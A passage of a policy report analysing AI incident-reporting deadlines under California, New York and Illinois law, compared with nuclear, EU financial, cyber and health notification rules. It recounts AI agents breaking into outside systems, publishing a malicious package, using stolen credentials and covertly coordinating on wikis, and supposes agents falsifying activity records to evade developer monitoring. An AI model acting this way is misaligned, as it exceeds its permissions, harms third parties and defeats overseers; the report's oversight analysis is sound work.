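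OpenAI admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It had something to tell Australia in August but chose to find out more first. A deadline counted from discovery or reasonable belief would forbid that delay, while one counted from determination might have allowed all of it.

Earlier notice probably would not have interrupted the agent, which had got in at least a month before OpenAI noticed. But it would have let Australian officials check sooner what the agent had seen and whether the way in was still open, and given them a better chance of finding logs from June before the usual deletion dates.

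OpenAI may have been so much faster with Hugging Face because the company had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, so there was little to gain from waiting. In the Australian case, nobody was looking. But Anthropic told its victims within days in July, even though the two it reached had noticed nothing, which complicates that explanation. OpenAI also had a practical reason to contact Hugging Face at once, because it had found the company's live credentials and needed its help to cancel them.

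### A package that was online for an hour

The fastest incident in the record is one of Anthropic's break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a model in a hacking exercise published a malicious software package on a public registry that it believed was part of a simulation. The registry's automatic security systems removed the package after roughly an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

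Even if Anthropic had noticed the package the moment it went up, a report filed at a 24-hour deadline would have come 23 hours after the package disappeared. No deadline that relies on one person writing a report and another reading it could have stopped those downloads, but the registry's automatic scanning prevented more.

Anthropic did not notice any of the three break-ins for weeks or months. The earliest took place in April. The company began searching its records on 23 July and found all three by the next day. It sent notices to the three organisations on Monday 27 July, the last day of a 72-hour limit counted from 24 July. It published its account on 30 July, while it was still trying to reach one of the organisations. The notices came too late to prevent the intrusions, but the victims could still change any stolen passwords and repair the weaknesses that had let the model in. In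 the most serious case, the model had reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

Anthropic started looking for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. It took Anthropic three days to find incidents that had gone unnoticed since April. If OpenAI had waited until 4 August, the last day of a 15-day limit, Anthropic's search might have started two weeks later, leaving three more organisations without a warning for that time. This is the best evidence in the 2026 record that a prompt report is useful after an incident has ended. But the benefit depended on OpenAI telling the public. A confidential report to a state office would have had the same effect only if the office had warned other developers.

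### Where the time went

Dividing each delay into detection, decision and filing shows how much of it a deadline could have affected. No law required a formal determination in any of these cases, so "decision" here means the time a developer took to establish what it had found. "Filing" means the time the developer then took to tell the victim or an authority.

| Incident | Detection | Decision | Filing | Longest part |
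|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | Same day | Detection |
| Medicare | 1 to 3 months | Most of 10 to 40 days, to judge by OpenAI's admission | Probably short | Probably detection |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | About 3 months for the earliest | 1 day | 3 days | Detection |
| Gemini's three break-ins | About 2 months | Unclear | Unclear; nearly 2 months to publication | Unclear |
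| False police tip | About 2 months | A few days to two weeks, with filing | See decision | Detection |
| Visa applications | At least 3½ months from the first one | A few days to two weeks, with filing | See decision | Detection |

Detection took the most time in four of the six cases, and probably in the Medicare case too. The Google case is hard to classify because the public dates don't show when the company told the victims. There is no sign in any of the six that a developer held back a completed report for weeks, though the Google dates don't rule it out. Cutting the filing time alone would have saved at most three days in the two cases with exact dates.

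In the Hugging Face row, detection dates from the alert of 19 July, because that alert led to the discovery. If detection is instead dated from the alert of 27 June, OpenAI detected its agents' misconduct two weeks before the break-in but failed to recognise what it had found. On that reading, the main failure was one of judgement, and better detection tools would not have fixed it. Staff would have needed an instruction to stop the tests when agents misbehaved in this way, whatever the explanation.

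Companies could assess incidents quickly. Anthropic needed about a day to pick out three incidents from 141,006 test runs. Hugging Face used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It published a sound description of the attack within about three days of its end, without knowing who was behind it. These examples weaken the argument that a developer needs a week or two before it can say anything useful. A full explanation may still take longer, and OpenAI did not publish its full technical report until late August.

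OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face was partly wrong, but the error would have done very little harm. OpenAI (2026) published the statement on 21 July, one day after making the link, and correctly named the victim, the cause and one of the two models. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The first statement also said that the agents had broken in to get the answers to their test, but METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. An official who acted on the first statement would have been wrong about the motive but would still have contacted the right companies.

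### What these cases leave out

Six incidents from three companies are too few to support a general claim about how fast AI incidents run. The sample also includes only disclosed incidents. It leaves out any that a developer caught within minutes and didn't disclose, which makes detection look slower than it is, and any that no one noticed, which makes detection look faster.

Some cases surfaced only because outsiders went looking. In September, Fortune (2026) described how researchers had found OpenAI agents using an obscure German wiki as a message board. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after the site received visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down, which is plausible but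 unproven. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that six groups of investigators later found that the agents had used more than ten other undisclosed websites in this way. None of this amounted to hacking. It matters for the timelines mainly because it shows that the disclosed cases are an incomplete sample.

The harm in the known cases was also small. None of the accounts describes a physical injury. Schneier quotes Hugging Face as saying that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with their tests. An attack on a hospital or a power grid might take longer to prepare, or be over in seconds, and legislators can't tell from these dates which is more likely.

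Some incidents were slow enough that a report due within days could still have helped. The visa applications ran from May to August. If Anthropic had noticed the first one on the day its model submitted it, even a report with a 15-day deadline would have reached the government by mid-June, at least six weeks before the last application. The false homicide tip was a single message, but police can investigate an invented killing for months. A correction within three days, or even 15, would have spared them most of that work.

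## Whether the 24-hour imminent-harm rule would give warning in time

California, New York and Illinois each require a frontier developer to alert an authority within 24 hours when an incident puts lives in immediate danger. This is the shortest deadline in the state laws, and it has not been publicly tested, because none of the publicly known AI incidents of 2026 is reported to have injured anyone. A developer owes the notice only when four conditions are all met, and many emergencies would not meet them all. Defenders of California's 15-day deadline can therefore point to this rule as an answer for only some emergencies.

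### The four conditions

Under the text that the California Legislature passed, the 24-hour deadline applies only if there is already a critical safety incident, the same event that a developer must report within 15 days. A danger outside that definition does not start the 24 hours, however serious it is.

The developer must then discover that the incident poses an imminent risk. The general rule's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", but the emergency rule gives no explicit starting point for its 24 hours. The natural reading is that they run from the discovery of the risk. On that reading, a developer that discovers an incident on Monday morning and realises on Friday morning that lives are at stake has until Saturday morning to report it.

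The 24-hour rule covers only imminent risks of death or serious physical injury, but the act defines neither "imminent" nor "serious physical injury". An agent about to cut the power to an intensive care ward clearly poses such a risk. A group using a model to design a pathogen it could release in two months may not pose an imminent risk, at least until the release is close.

The developer must notify an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The developer chooses the authority and needs to notify only one. A call to a city police department could therefore satisfy the rule, although CalMatters summarised it as a report to the state. The Office of Emergency Services might not learn of the incident until it receives the general report, which is due within 15 days of discovery. Only that office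 has a duty under the act to review developers' reports, so the police department would not have to assess the notice or pass it on.

The act does not prescribe a form for the emergency notice, which should make it quick to give. But the act's exemption from public records requests covers incident reports submitted to the Office of Emergency Services, not those made to the police. Other exemptions may protect police files, but a cautious lawyer would want to check before letting an engineer speak freely, which could delay the notice.

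### Harm before the warning

Three of the four parts of the incident definition require harm to have happened already, so under them the 24-hour rule can warn only of further harm. For example, if a developer loses control of a model or a thief takes its weights, the event becomes a critical safety incident once someone is injured as a result. The notice might then protect other people.

The threshold is much higher when a person deliberately misuses a model that is otherwise under control. The only reporting category that normally applies is catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. On a strict reading, a warning about a poisoning would be required only after it had killed or seriously injured 51 people.

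A court might read the definition more broadly. The act requires courts to construe it liberally, and its findings list keeping authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" as one purpose of reporting. Under that reading, the first deaths in an attack still spreading might count as harm from a catastrophic risk that was coming true. But a developer that did not want to report could still defend the strict reading.

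In September 2025, after amendments had narrowed the definition, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still illustrated the emergency rule with a model that had helped develop a bioweapon. But if nobody has released the weapon, it has caused no injury or catastrophic harm, so there is probably no critical safety incident and no duty to give notice unless the model also deceived its developer. A press release on the California State Senate website likewise listed "model-enabled CBRN threats" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) among the incidents to be reported, although the act generally requires the threat to have caused harm.

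Two parts of the definition can apply before anyone is hurt. The part on catastrophic harm can apply once property damage passes $1 billion, and the part on deception requires no harm. Suppose an agent that controls chemical dosing at a waterworks disables an alarm and hides this by sending its developer false activity records. If the concealment shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, it counts as an incident, and the danger to people drinking the water could start the 24-hour deadline. The deception part applies only if the agent deceives its developer in a way that undermines the developer's controls or monitoring, so it would not cover an agent that deceived only the waterworks.

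### The New York and Illinois versions

New York and Illinois copied California's emergency sentence almost word for word, so their rules have the same gaps. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the act passed by the Illinois General Assembly both make notice to an appropriate authority depend on a critical safety incident and the discovery of an imminent risk. One call to the FBI might satisfy all three states' rules because they are so similar, though none of the acts confirms this.

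The states differ mainly in their general deadlines, which still apply if a developer fails to recognise an imminent danger. The developer must report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, but California may not receive a report for 15 days.

Because the two deadlines start from different events, the emergency notice can also be due after the ordinary report. Suppose a developer has grounds for a reasonable belief on Monday at 9:00 and discovers on Wednesday at noon that people are in imminent danger. Its ordinary 72-hour report is due on Thursday at 9:00, and its 24-hour emergency notice is due that day at noon. Legislators could prevent this by counting both deadlines from reasonable belief.

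### An agent disrupts a hospital network

The next three cases are invented, and "hour 0" is when each incident starts. In the first, an AI agent that a supply company uses to place orders goes beyond its instructions, enters a California hospital's network and shuts down the medication records. It does not hide its activity from its developer.

| Hour | What happens | Position under the 24-hour rule |
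|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent begins shutting down the records | Nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, so there is no critical safety incident |
| 2 | The hospital sends ambulances elsewhere | No change |
| 6 | The developer detects the activity, stops the agent and sees that patients are in danger | The developer knows of the danger, but there is still no incident |
| 10 | A nurse working without the records gives a patient a fatal dose | An incident probably now exists, but the developer doesn't know of the death |
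| 30 | The hospital, whose records are still down, tells the developer | The 24 hours begin |
| 54 | The 24 hours expire | Latest lawful notice |

The rule probably applies from hour 30, which would give the developer until hour 54 to notify an authority, which could be the police, the FBI or a state health agency. By then, the developer has known for two days that patients were in danger. A responsible company would have phoned the hospital and the authorities at hour 6, but the rule did not require either call, and even at hour 54 it does not require the developer to tell the hospital.

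Small changes in the facts change the answer. If the agent had falsified its activity records to get around the developer's monitoring, the deception part might have applied when the developer found out at hour 6, and the notice would have been due at hour 30. If a criminal had directed the agent, the developer could argue that it had never lost control of the model. One death would then not be enough, and the rule would probably not apply.

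### A thief copies model weights

In the second case, a thief copies a frontier model's weights at hour 0, and the developer confirms the theft at hour 40. Nobody knows who has the weights or what they will be used for.

None of the three state acts requires a report at this point, because they cover theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer would probably call the FBI, but can choose when to call and what to say. These early hours may be the best time to trace the transfer or seize the server that received the weights, since the thief can make more copies at any time.

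Suppose that on day 30 someone uses the stolen model to disable safety controls at a chemical plant, and a worker is burned. On day 33, investigators tell the developer that its model was responsible and that the attackers are about to hit another plant. There is now both an incident and an imminent danger, so the developer must alert an appropriate authority by day 34, probably the same investigators who told it. The general report would be due on day 36 in New York and Illinois and on day 48 in California.

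The outcome would be different if the model had copied its own weights by deceiving its developer. That might be a critical safety incident even if no one was injured, in which case the general deadlines would apply. The 24-hour rule would still require imminent physical danger, which an escaped copy does not create by itself.

### A cyberattack spreads and costs money

In the third case, an unsupervised agent releases a program that copies itself from company to company and destroys business records. The developer detects this at hour 8 and stops the agent, but the program keeps spreading. The damage passes $1 billion at hour 20, but the developer doesn't receive an estimate showing this until hour 72.

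The attack has been a critical safety incident since hour 20, because records are property and the loss exceeds the threshold. But if nobody is in physical danger, the 24-hour rule never applies, even while the program is still spreading. The developer must report to the New York and Illinois agencies by hour 144 (day 6) if the estimate is what first gives it grounds for a reasonable belief. It has until day 18 to report to California's office.

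Only damage to or loss of property counts towards the threshold. A fall in the victims' share prices does not count, and it is unclear whether sales lost while their systems were down would. A developer could spend weeks calculating the property damage after the program had stopped spreading.

Suppose instead that the program also disables an ambulance dispatch centre at hour 30, and the developer hears at once. People may now die, but the developer doesn't yet know that the damage is large enough to make the attack a critical safety incident. If it learns this only from the estimate of damage to business records at hour 72, and the centre is still down, the duty to warn about the ambulances starts then and the notice is due at hour 96.

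### How California's hospitals report

California's reporting rule for hospitals, which has two deadlines, avoids some of these problems. The section of the Health and Safety Code reproduced by Counsel Stack requires a hospital to report an adverse event to the state health department within five days, or within 24 hours if the event poses a continuing and pressing danger to patients, staff or visitors.

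| | Hospital rule | California's AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 5 days | 15 days |
| Emergency deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Both count from | Detection of the event | Ordinary: discovery of the incident; emergency: apparently, discovery of the imminent risk |
| Emergency test | Ongoing urgent or emergent threat to welfare, health or safety | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
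| Recipient | The same department for both | Office of Emergency Services for ordinary reports; an appropriate authority for emergencies |

The hospital's 24 hours start when it detects the event, even if the staff take another day to recognise how dangerous it is. A hospital that is slow to assess the threat may miss its deadline, so it has a reason to assess it early. Under the AI rule, slow assessment delays the deadline.

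The hospital rule also requires hospitals to report some events whether or not anyone was harmed, such as discharging an infant to the wrong person or finding the wrong gas in a patient's oxygen line. A ward manager can recognise these events without a legal opinion. Most other events on the list must involve a death or serious disability, but the law defines "serious disability" in some detail, partly by whether an impairment lasts more than seven days.

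In the invented hospital case, a fatal medication error is an adverse event. If the hospital detected the error at hour 10 and other patients were still in danger, it would have to report to the health department by hour 34, which is 20 hours before the developer's latest possible notice. It would also have to inform the person responsible for the patient by the time it reported. The AI acts give victims no similar right to be told.

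A hospital can examine its own patients and usually knows whether a threat is continuing, while an AI developer may see only the commands its agent sent to a remote computer. The state could still count the developer's 24 hours from detection if it accepted a notice that left most of the consequences unknown.

### Notices since January 2026

No developer or agency appears to have announced a notice under the 24-hour rule since it took effect in California. The year's known incidents would not have required one. An emergency services official told a hearing that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

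The lack of public notices is weak evidence that developers have given none, because a company could have called any police force or federal agency and neither side would have had to publish the call. The state's first anonymised summary, required from January 2027, covers only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, so a police notice would not appear in it unless the incident also reached that office.

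### Keeping the rule narrow or widening it

The case for a narrow rule is that emergency calls should be rare enough for recipients to take them seriously. Police respond to threats to life at any hour, but most forces have no staff who could assess an agent's odd behaviour in a test environment. If developers reported every such episode within a day, officers might treat the next call as another false alarm. Limiting the duty to death and serious injury also gives engineers a reason to call senior managers at night.

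The rule would probably produce few false alarms, but the duty it imposes is less clear than this argument assumes. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to set up workflows for distinguishing a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet the 72-hour deadline and possibly the 24-hour one. The advice is sensible, but it has developers classify the incident legally before they make the emergency call. An engineer can often tell that patients are in danger before anyone knows whether the incident meets the statutory definition.

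The smallest useful change would remove the requirement for a critical safety incident. A developer would have 24 hours to report after learning facts that gave it reasonable grounds to believe its model was contributing to an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The rule would still cover only these risks, so it should add few false alarms. It would cover the staff's bioweapon example once the danger was imminent, and bring the hospital notice forward by a day.

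A wider rule would also cover serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as power, water or hospitals, even without proof that anyone was in immediate danger. The EU already sets a two-day limit for some incidents of this kind. Infrastructure failures can injure people in ways a developer cannot see, which is a good reason to let officials judge the danger. The law would need to define "serious disruption"; otherwise, a brief fault on a hospital's public website could trigger an emergency call.

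The widest option would cover uncontained events, which are those the developer knows it has not stopped, such as stolen weights in unknown hands or a malicious program that is still spreading. The table applies the present rule and two alternatives to the invented cases. Deadlines under the alternatives run from the hour the developer learned the relevant facts.

| Case | Present rule | Imminent physical danger, no incident needed | Any uncontained event |
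|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital network | Hour 54 | Hour 30 | Hour 30, if the continuing outage counts as uncontained |
| Stolen weights | Day 34, after an injury | Day 34, when another attack is imminent | Hour 64 |
| Spreading program, financial loss only | No notice | No notice | Hour 32 |
| Spreading program, ambulance centre disabled | Hour 96 | Hour 54 | Hour 32 |

The uncontained-event rule works best in these cases because it requires notice while the outcome is still unknown. It would also produce more reports of events that prove harmless. To limit these, the state could exclude events that stayed inside the developer's own systems. It could also send the remaining reports to a cybersecurity desk instead of the police. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center is a possible recipient, since its web page already has information about the act.

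*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. The monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed could help developers notice danger sooner, but it would not by itself remove the 24-hour rule's requirement for a critical safety incident.

California would need new legislation to make any of these changes, because the Office of Emergency Services has no general power to rewrite the reporting rules. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the act covers, but this duty does not extend to the definition of "critical safety incident". New York's regulator has broader rulemaking power and might be able to explain what "imminent" means, though it could not remove a condition written into the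 statute.

A rule for uncontained events would also depend on the developer's judgment of whether it had contained them. In early July 2026, OpenAI's staff wrongly believed they had solved the problem with their agents. A developer that made the same mistake under the wider rule could decide in good faith that it had nothing to report. To cover that case, the duty to report would have to start when the developer detected the loss of control and continue even if it believed it had regained control.

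## How nuclear, financial, cyber and health rules time the first alert

When an American nuclear plant crosses an emergency threshold, its operators have 15 minutes to classify and declare the emergency, even if they think they can fix the problem. They may not delay the declaration while they try to return the plant to normal. None of the AI laws separately limits how long a developer can take to decide whether an incident must be reported. Some other fields set such a limit, while others leave the decision to the company.

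### Fifteen minutes to decide, fifteen to call

The nuclear timetable comes from two federal regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50* and the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (the eCFR is the online edition of the same code). It works as follows:

1. Before the plant opens, the company draws up its emergency action levels, the instrument readings and events that will count as an emergency. It agrees the first set with state and local authorities, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it. The company goes through the levels with those authorities again every year.
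2. Each level belongs to one of four classes: notification of unusual event, alert, site area emergency or general emergency.
3. Once the operators have indications that the plant has exceeded a level, the company must be able to assess, classify and declare the emergency within 15 minutes.
4. It must be able to notify state and local agencies within 15 minutes of the declaration. Those agencies must be able to decide promptly whether to alert the public. The warning system's design goal is to reach people nearby within about another 15 minutes.
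5. The company calls the NRC straight after the local agencies, and no later than one hour after the declaration. For an alert or anything more serious, it also switches on a live data link to the NRC within that hour.
6. While the event lasts, the company immediately reports any worsening, any change of class, the results of its assessments and anything about the plant's behaviour that it does not understand.

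State and local officials should therefore hear within 30 minutes of the first clear indication, and the NRC within 75.

The operators can decide this quickly because the company made most of the decisions years earlier. In one plant's table of action levels, published by the NRC, a confirmed security threat is an unusual event, an attack on the land the company controls is an alert, and an attack inside the inner protected area is a site area emergency. The plant also declares an unusual event if a fire alarm sounds in certain areas and staff cannot verify within 30 minutes whether there is a fire. OpenAI's new procedure for severe alerts also allows 30 minutes, but it leads staff to pause the activity, not to call anyone outside the company.

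The table also lets the emergency coordinator use judgement to declare an emergency over conditions it doesn't list. An AI regulator would need a similar clause, since its first list would certainly be incomplete.

### Why the NRC made the limit binding

The NRC tried a voluntary goal first. In 1995 it told its staff that 15 minutes was a reasonable time for classifying an emergency, and the industry later adopted the goal as a performance measure. Plants did well in drills, but in real events between 2000 and 2009 the NRC found 13 cases in which a plant declared an emergency too late or not at all, according to the Federal Register (2011), the US government's official journal.

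None of those events was serious enough to require action to protect the public. The NRC made the limit binding anyway, because the same weakness could have appeared in a worse accident. Thirteen cases among roughly 100 reactors in ten years is not many, and a failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many declarations came on time. The count also ends before the binding rule took effect in December 2011, so it can't show whether the rule worked. For AI, the more useful finding may be that good results in drills did not guarantee prompt declarations in real events.

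The binding rule requires a nuclear plant to maintain the *capability* to declare an emergency within 15 minutes. According to the Federal Register, the NRC chose this over a strict requirement to meet the limit every time because operators might have more urgent work to protect the public. The NRC can accept a late declaration if the delay did not deprive state and local authorities of the chance to act, and if the company could not reasonably have foreseen and prevented the cause.

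This partly answers the complaint that reporting takes experts away from an emergency. A plant must also show, in a detailed analysis, that no one on shift has duties that would keep them from doing their part of the emergency plan on time. AI developers could do the same by naming a duty officer to report the incident while the engineers contain it.

### Reports on lesser events

Nuclear plants also report many events that are not emergencies, within one, four or eight hours. A plant has four hours to report an event if it plans a news release about it or has told another government agency. It has eight hours to report a condition that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if nobody needed the system at the time. The state AI acts mostly exclude near misses like this.

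Most of these limits run from the event itself. The NRC (1980) introduced the first version of the rule less than a year after the accident at Three Mile Island, and it also counted from the event, allowing one hour after a significant event occurred. Counting from onset is reasonable where sensors report a fault within seconds, but it would be a strange rule for AI developers at present. In the Medicare case, any deadline of days counted from the event would have passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

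The nuclear rule on cyberattacks is closer to the AI problem. According to FindLaw's text of the rule, a plant has four hours from discovery to report an attack that could have harmed its safety, security or emergency functions. The same limit applies to a *suspected* attack by someone with access to its computer systems, even if nothing has broken. An AI agent running inside its developer's network is more like that insider than an outside hacker.

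The 15-minute limits may change. They were still in the federal code in late August 2026, but the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes to make emergency planning more flexible and to remove prescriptive wording that matters less for safety. The proposal's summary does not mention the 15 minutes. Separately, the NRC (2025) agreed to consider a petition asking it to ensure that protective actions in a general emergency would do more good than harm. PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* describes the notification timetable as part of that review. The petition is mainly about evacuations and similar measures, which can injure people who were in little danger from radiation. It is a stronger reason for authorities to avoid acting too fast on an alert than for a plant to delay sending one.

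### Limits on the decision in finance and public health

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under a supplementary regulation, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301, a firm must send its first notice of a major computer incident within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Another supplementary regulation sets numerical thresholds for several of the tests for "major", such as more than two hours' downtime of a critical service or costs above €100,000, so staff can classify an incident partly by comparing figures with these thresholds.

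The 24-hour outer limit does not apply if a firm classifies an incident as major only after the 24 hours have passed. The firm then has four hours from that classification to report. This is fair for an incident that starts small and grows, but it also helps a firm that was slow to classify. The supervisor can still ask why the firm took so long, but it can tell when the firm became aware of the incident only if the firm kept good records.

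The International Health Regulations bind governments instead of companies. A country must be able to assess reports of an urgent health event within 48 hours, and it must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment if the event may be an international emergency. Officials ask whether the event's impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it carries a significant risk of international spread, and whether it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to any two of these four questions is yes, the country notifies the WHO. For certain diseases, including smallpox, a single case requires notification regardless of the answers. Officials don't need to know the cause of an illness before they report it.

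The regulations also let an outsider's report trigger a deadline. When the WHO hears of an outbreak from an unofficial source, it can ask the country to verify the report, and the country has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. The state AI acts have no similar process for verifying outside reports.

Aviation shows some of what extra reporters can add. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation reporting systems received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added details to another 7%. These figures don't measure how quickly the reports arrived.

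### Staged reports under NIS2

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 sets cybersecurity duties for companies in energy, transport, health, digital services and other sectors. It divides the report into stages:

- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, the company sends an early warning. This indicates, where applicable, whether the company suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether the incident could affect other countries.
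- Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact.
- Within one month of that notification, it sends a final report that covers the probable cause and what the company has done about it. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead and the final report later.

The early warning contains almost nothing that a company could get badly wrong. It leaves out the root cause and the full extent of the damage, which developers say they need time to establish. Under the directive, notifying also does not by itself increase a company's liability, which is more protection than the state AI acts provide.

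NIS2 sets no separate deadline for deciding whether an incident is significant. The 24 hours begin when the company becomes aware of a *significant* incident, so a company can argue about when it understood the significance, much as a provider can under Article 73 of the AI Act. The argument is harder to make under NIS2 because an incident counts as significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption or considerable damage, so a company cannot wait for the damage to happen.

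### Where the company decides

The US securities rule gives companies more discretion over timing. A listed company must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but the rule sets no limit in hours or days.

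This arrangement makes sense for investors, since a company that publishes too early may mislead the market or help an attacker who is still in its systems. It would make a poor crisis trigger because the company discloses the incident after lawyers and executives have weighed its effect on the business. An incident that is dangerous to other people can also be immaterial to a large company's finances.

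American banks must notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred. An email or phone call is enough. The regulators expected banks to take a reasonable time to make that determination, but set no limit. A bank facing a fast attack has good reason to call, because its regulator can help it and will examine it again next year. AI developers have no comparable relationship with the state offices that will receive their reports.

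The banking rule also requires a company that provides computer services to banks to notify its bank customers as soon as possible when it determines that an incident has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, the services it provides them for four hours or more. AI laws have no similar requirement. In the weekend intrusion, such a duty would have required the developer to tell the company whose systems its agent had entered.

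Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, a guide for companies, recommends involving lawyers in assessing an incident so that the assessment forms part of a privileged internal investigation. Companies have legitimate reasons to want confidential legal advice, but a regulator may then be unable to demand the documents that show when a company reached its conclusion.

### The critical-infrastructure rule that is still pending

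The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would bring many more American companies under a federal reporting deadline. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a proposed rule in April 2024. A company would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

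More than four years after Congress passed the act, these duties still do not apply. Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that the target date for the final rule moved from October 2025 to May 2026 and then to September 2026. CISA missed that date as well. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still open on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

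Like CIRCIA, the New York and Illinois AI acts combine a 72-hour deadline with a reasonable-belief standard. CIRCIA's rule has not yet started, so legislators in the two states had no results to learn from. If the dates hold, all three rules will start within a few months of one another.

### The same intrusion under seven rules

The table applies these rules' time limits to the weekend intrusion to show how each one works, although none of the rules specifically covers it. As before, the agent gets in on Saturday, and the developer detects it on Monday, has grounds for a reasonable belief on Tuesday and reaches a determination on Thursday, all at 9:00. The table assumes that the developer becomes aware of the intrusion when it detects it.

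| Timetable | Limit on the decision | Latest first alert | Time since onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | 15 minutes from clear indications | Monday, 9:30 | 2 days and 30 minutes |
| NIS2 | None separately; 24 hours from awareness to early warning | Tuesday, 9:00 | 3 days |
| DORA | 24 hours from awareness, unless the firm classifies late | Tuesday, 9:00, or Thursday, 13:00 | 3 days, or 5 days and 4 hours |
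| International Health Regulations | 48 hours to assess | Thursday, 9:00 | 5 days |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | None separately; 72 hours from reasonable belief | Friday, 9:00 | 6 days |
| US banking rule | None | Friday, 21:00 | 6½ days |
| US securities rule | "Without unreasonable delay" | Wednesday of the following week | 11 days |

If the lawyers take another two weeks to reach their determination, the banking and securities deadlines and the later DORA deadline all fall two weeks later. The nuclear, NIS2, health and CIRCIA deadlines don't change, as long as nobody disputes when the developer first had the facts. Because the clocks start at different points, the 24-hour NIS2 early warning is due three and a half days before the 36-hour banking notice even without that delay, although the two limits differ by only 12 hours.

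A nuclear control room has operators on duty at all hours. Without an equivalent, the developer would still lose two days because nobody is watching on Saturday, and the nuclear rule's 15-minute timetable would save only a day compared with NIS2.

### A slow alert and a fast one

The best-known test of a limit on decision time comes from public health. In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan noticed patients with an unexplained pneumonia, and on 30 December the city's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from public and informal sources, not from a formal notification by China. On 1 January 2020, it asked China to verify the reports. The International Health Regulations allow 24 hours for a first reply, but the WHO received information about 44 cases on 3 January.

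The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its member states' request, reviewed this sequence and concluded in May 2021 that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. The panel also faulted delays after notification. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, 30 days after it first heard of the outbreak, but the panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. Many governments then waited through February to see what would happen.

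The 48-hour and 24-hour limits did not produce a prompt formal notice, and the WHO has no power to fine a country that misses them. The WHO learned of the outbreak anyway because information about it was already circulating in public. There may be no such public information about an AI incident. For example, the victims that Anthropic contacted in July had noticed nothing.

South Africa's report of the Omicron variant was much faster. The earliest known sample dated from 9 November 2021, and South African scientists recognised the variant about two weeks later. The country reported it to the WHO on 24 November, and the WHO classified it as a variant of concern two days later. Nearly all the delay came before detection, as in most of the AI incidents of 2026. South Africa could report within days because a network of laboratories routinely sequenced the virus and its scientists could recognise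 a worrying result.

Other governments responded by banning travel from southern Africa, some within a day or two. Whether or not the bans were medically justified, they showed health ministries that reporting promptly can harm the country that reports. An AI developer that loses customers after reporting early, while a rival stays quiet, will draw the same conclusion.

The two outbreaks suggest that a legal limit on decision time is not enough by itself. South Africa also had the means to recognise the event and chose to report it. Two outbreaks cannot show that one set of deadlines works better than another, particularly since the same regulations applied to both.

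### What AI developers could copy

Ortega argues that the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research are good models for AI because the worst accidents in each field could kill thousands of people within months. That is a reason to take AI incidents as seriously as nuclear ones, but it does not show that a developer could classify an incident in 15 minutes. The speed of classification depends on what staff can observe and whether anyone has agreed what those observations mean.

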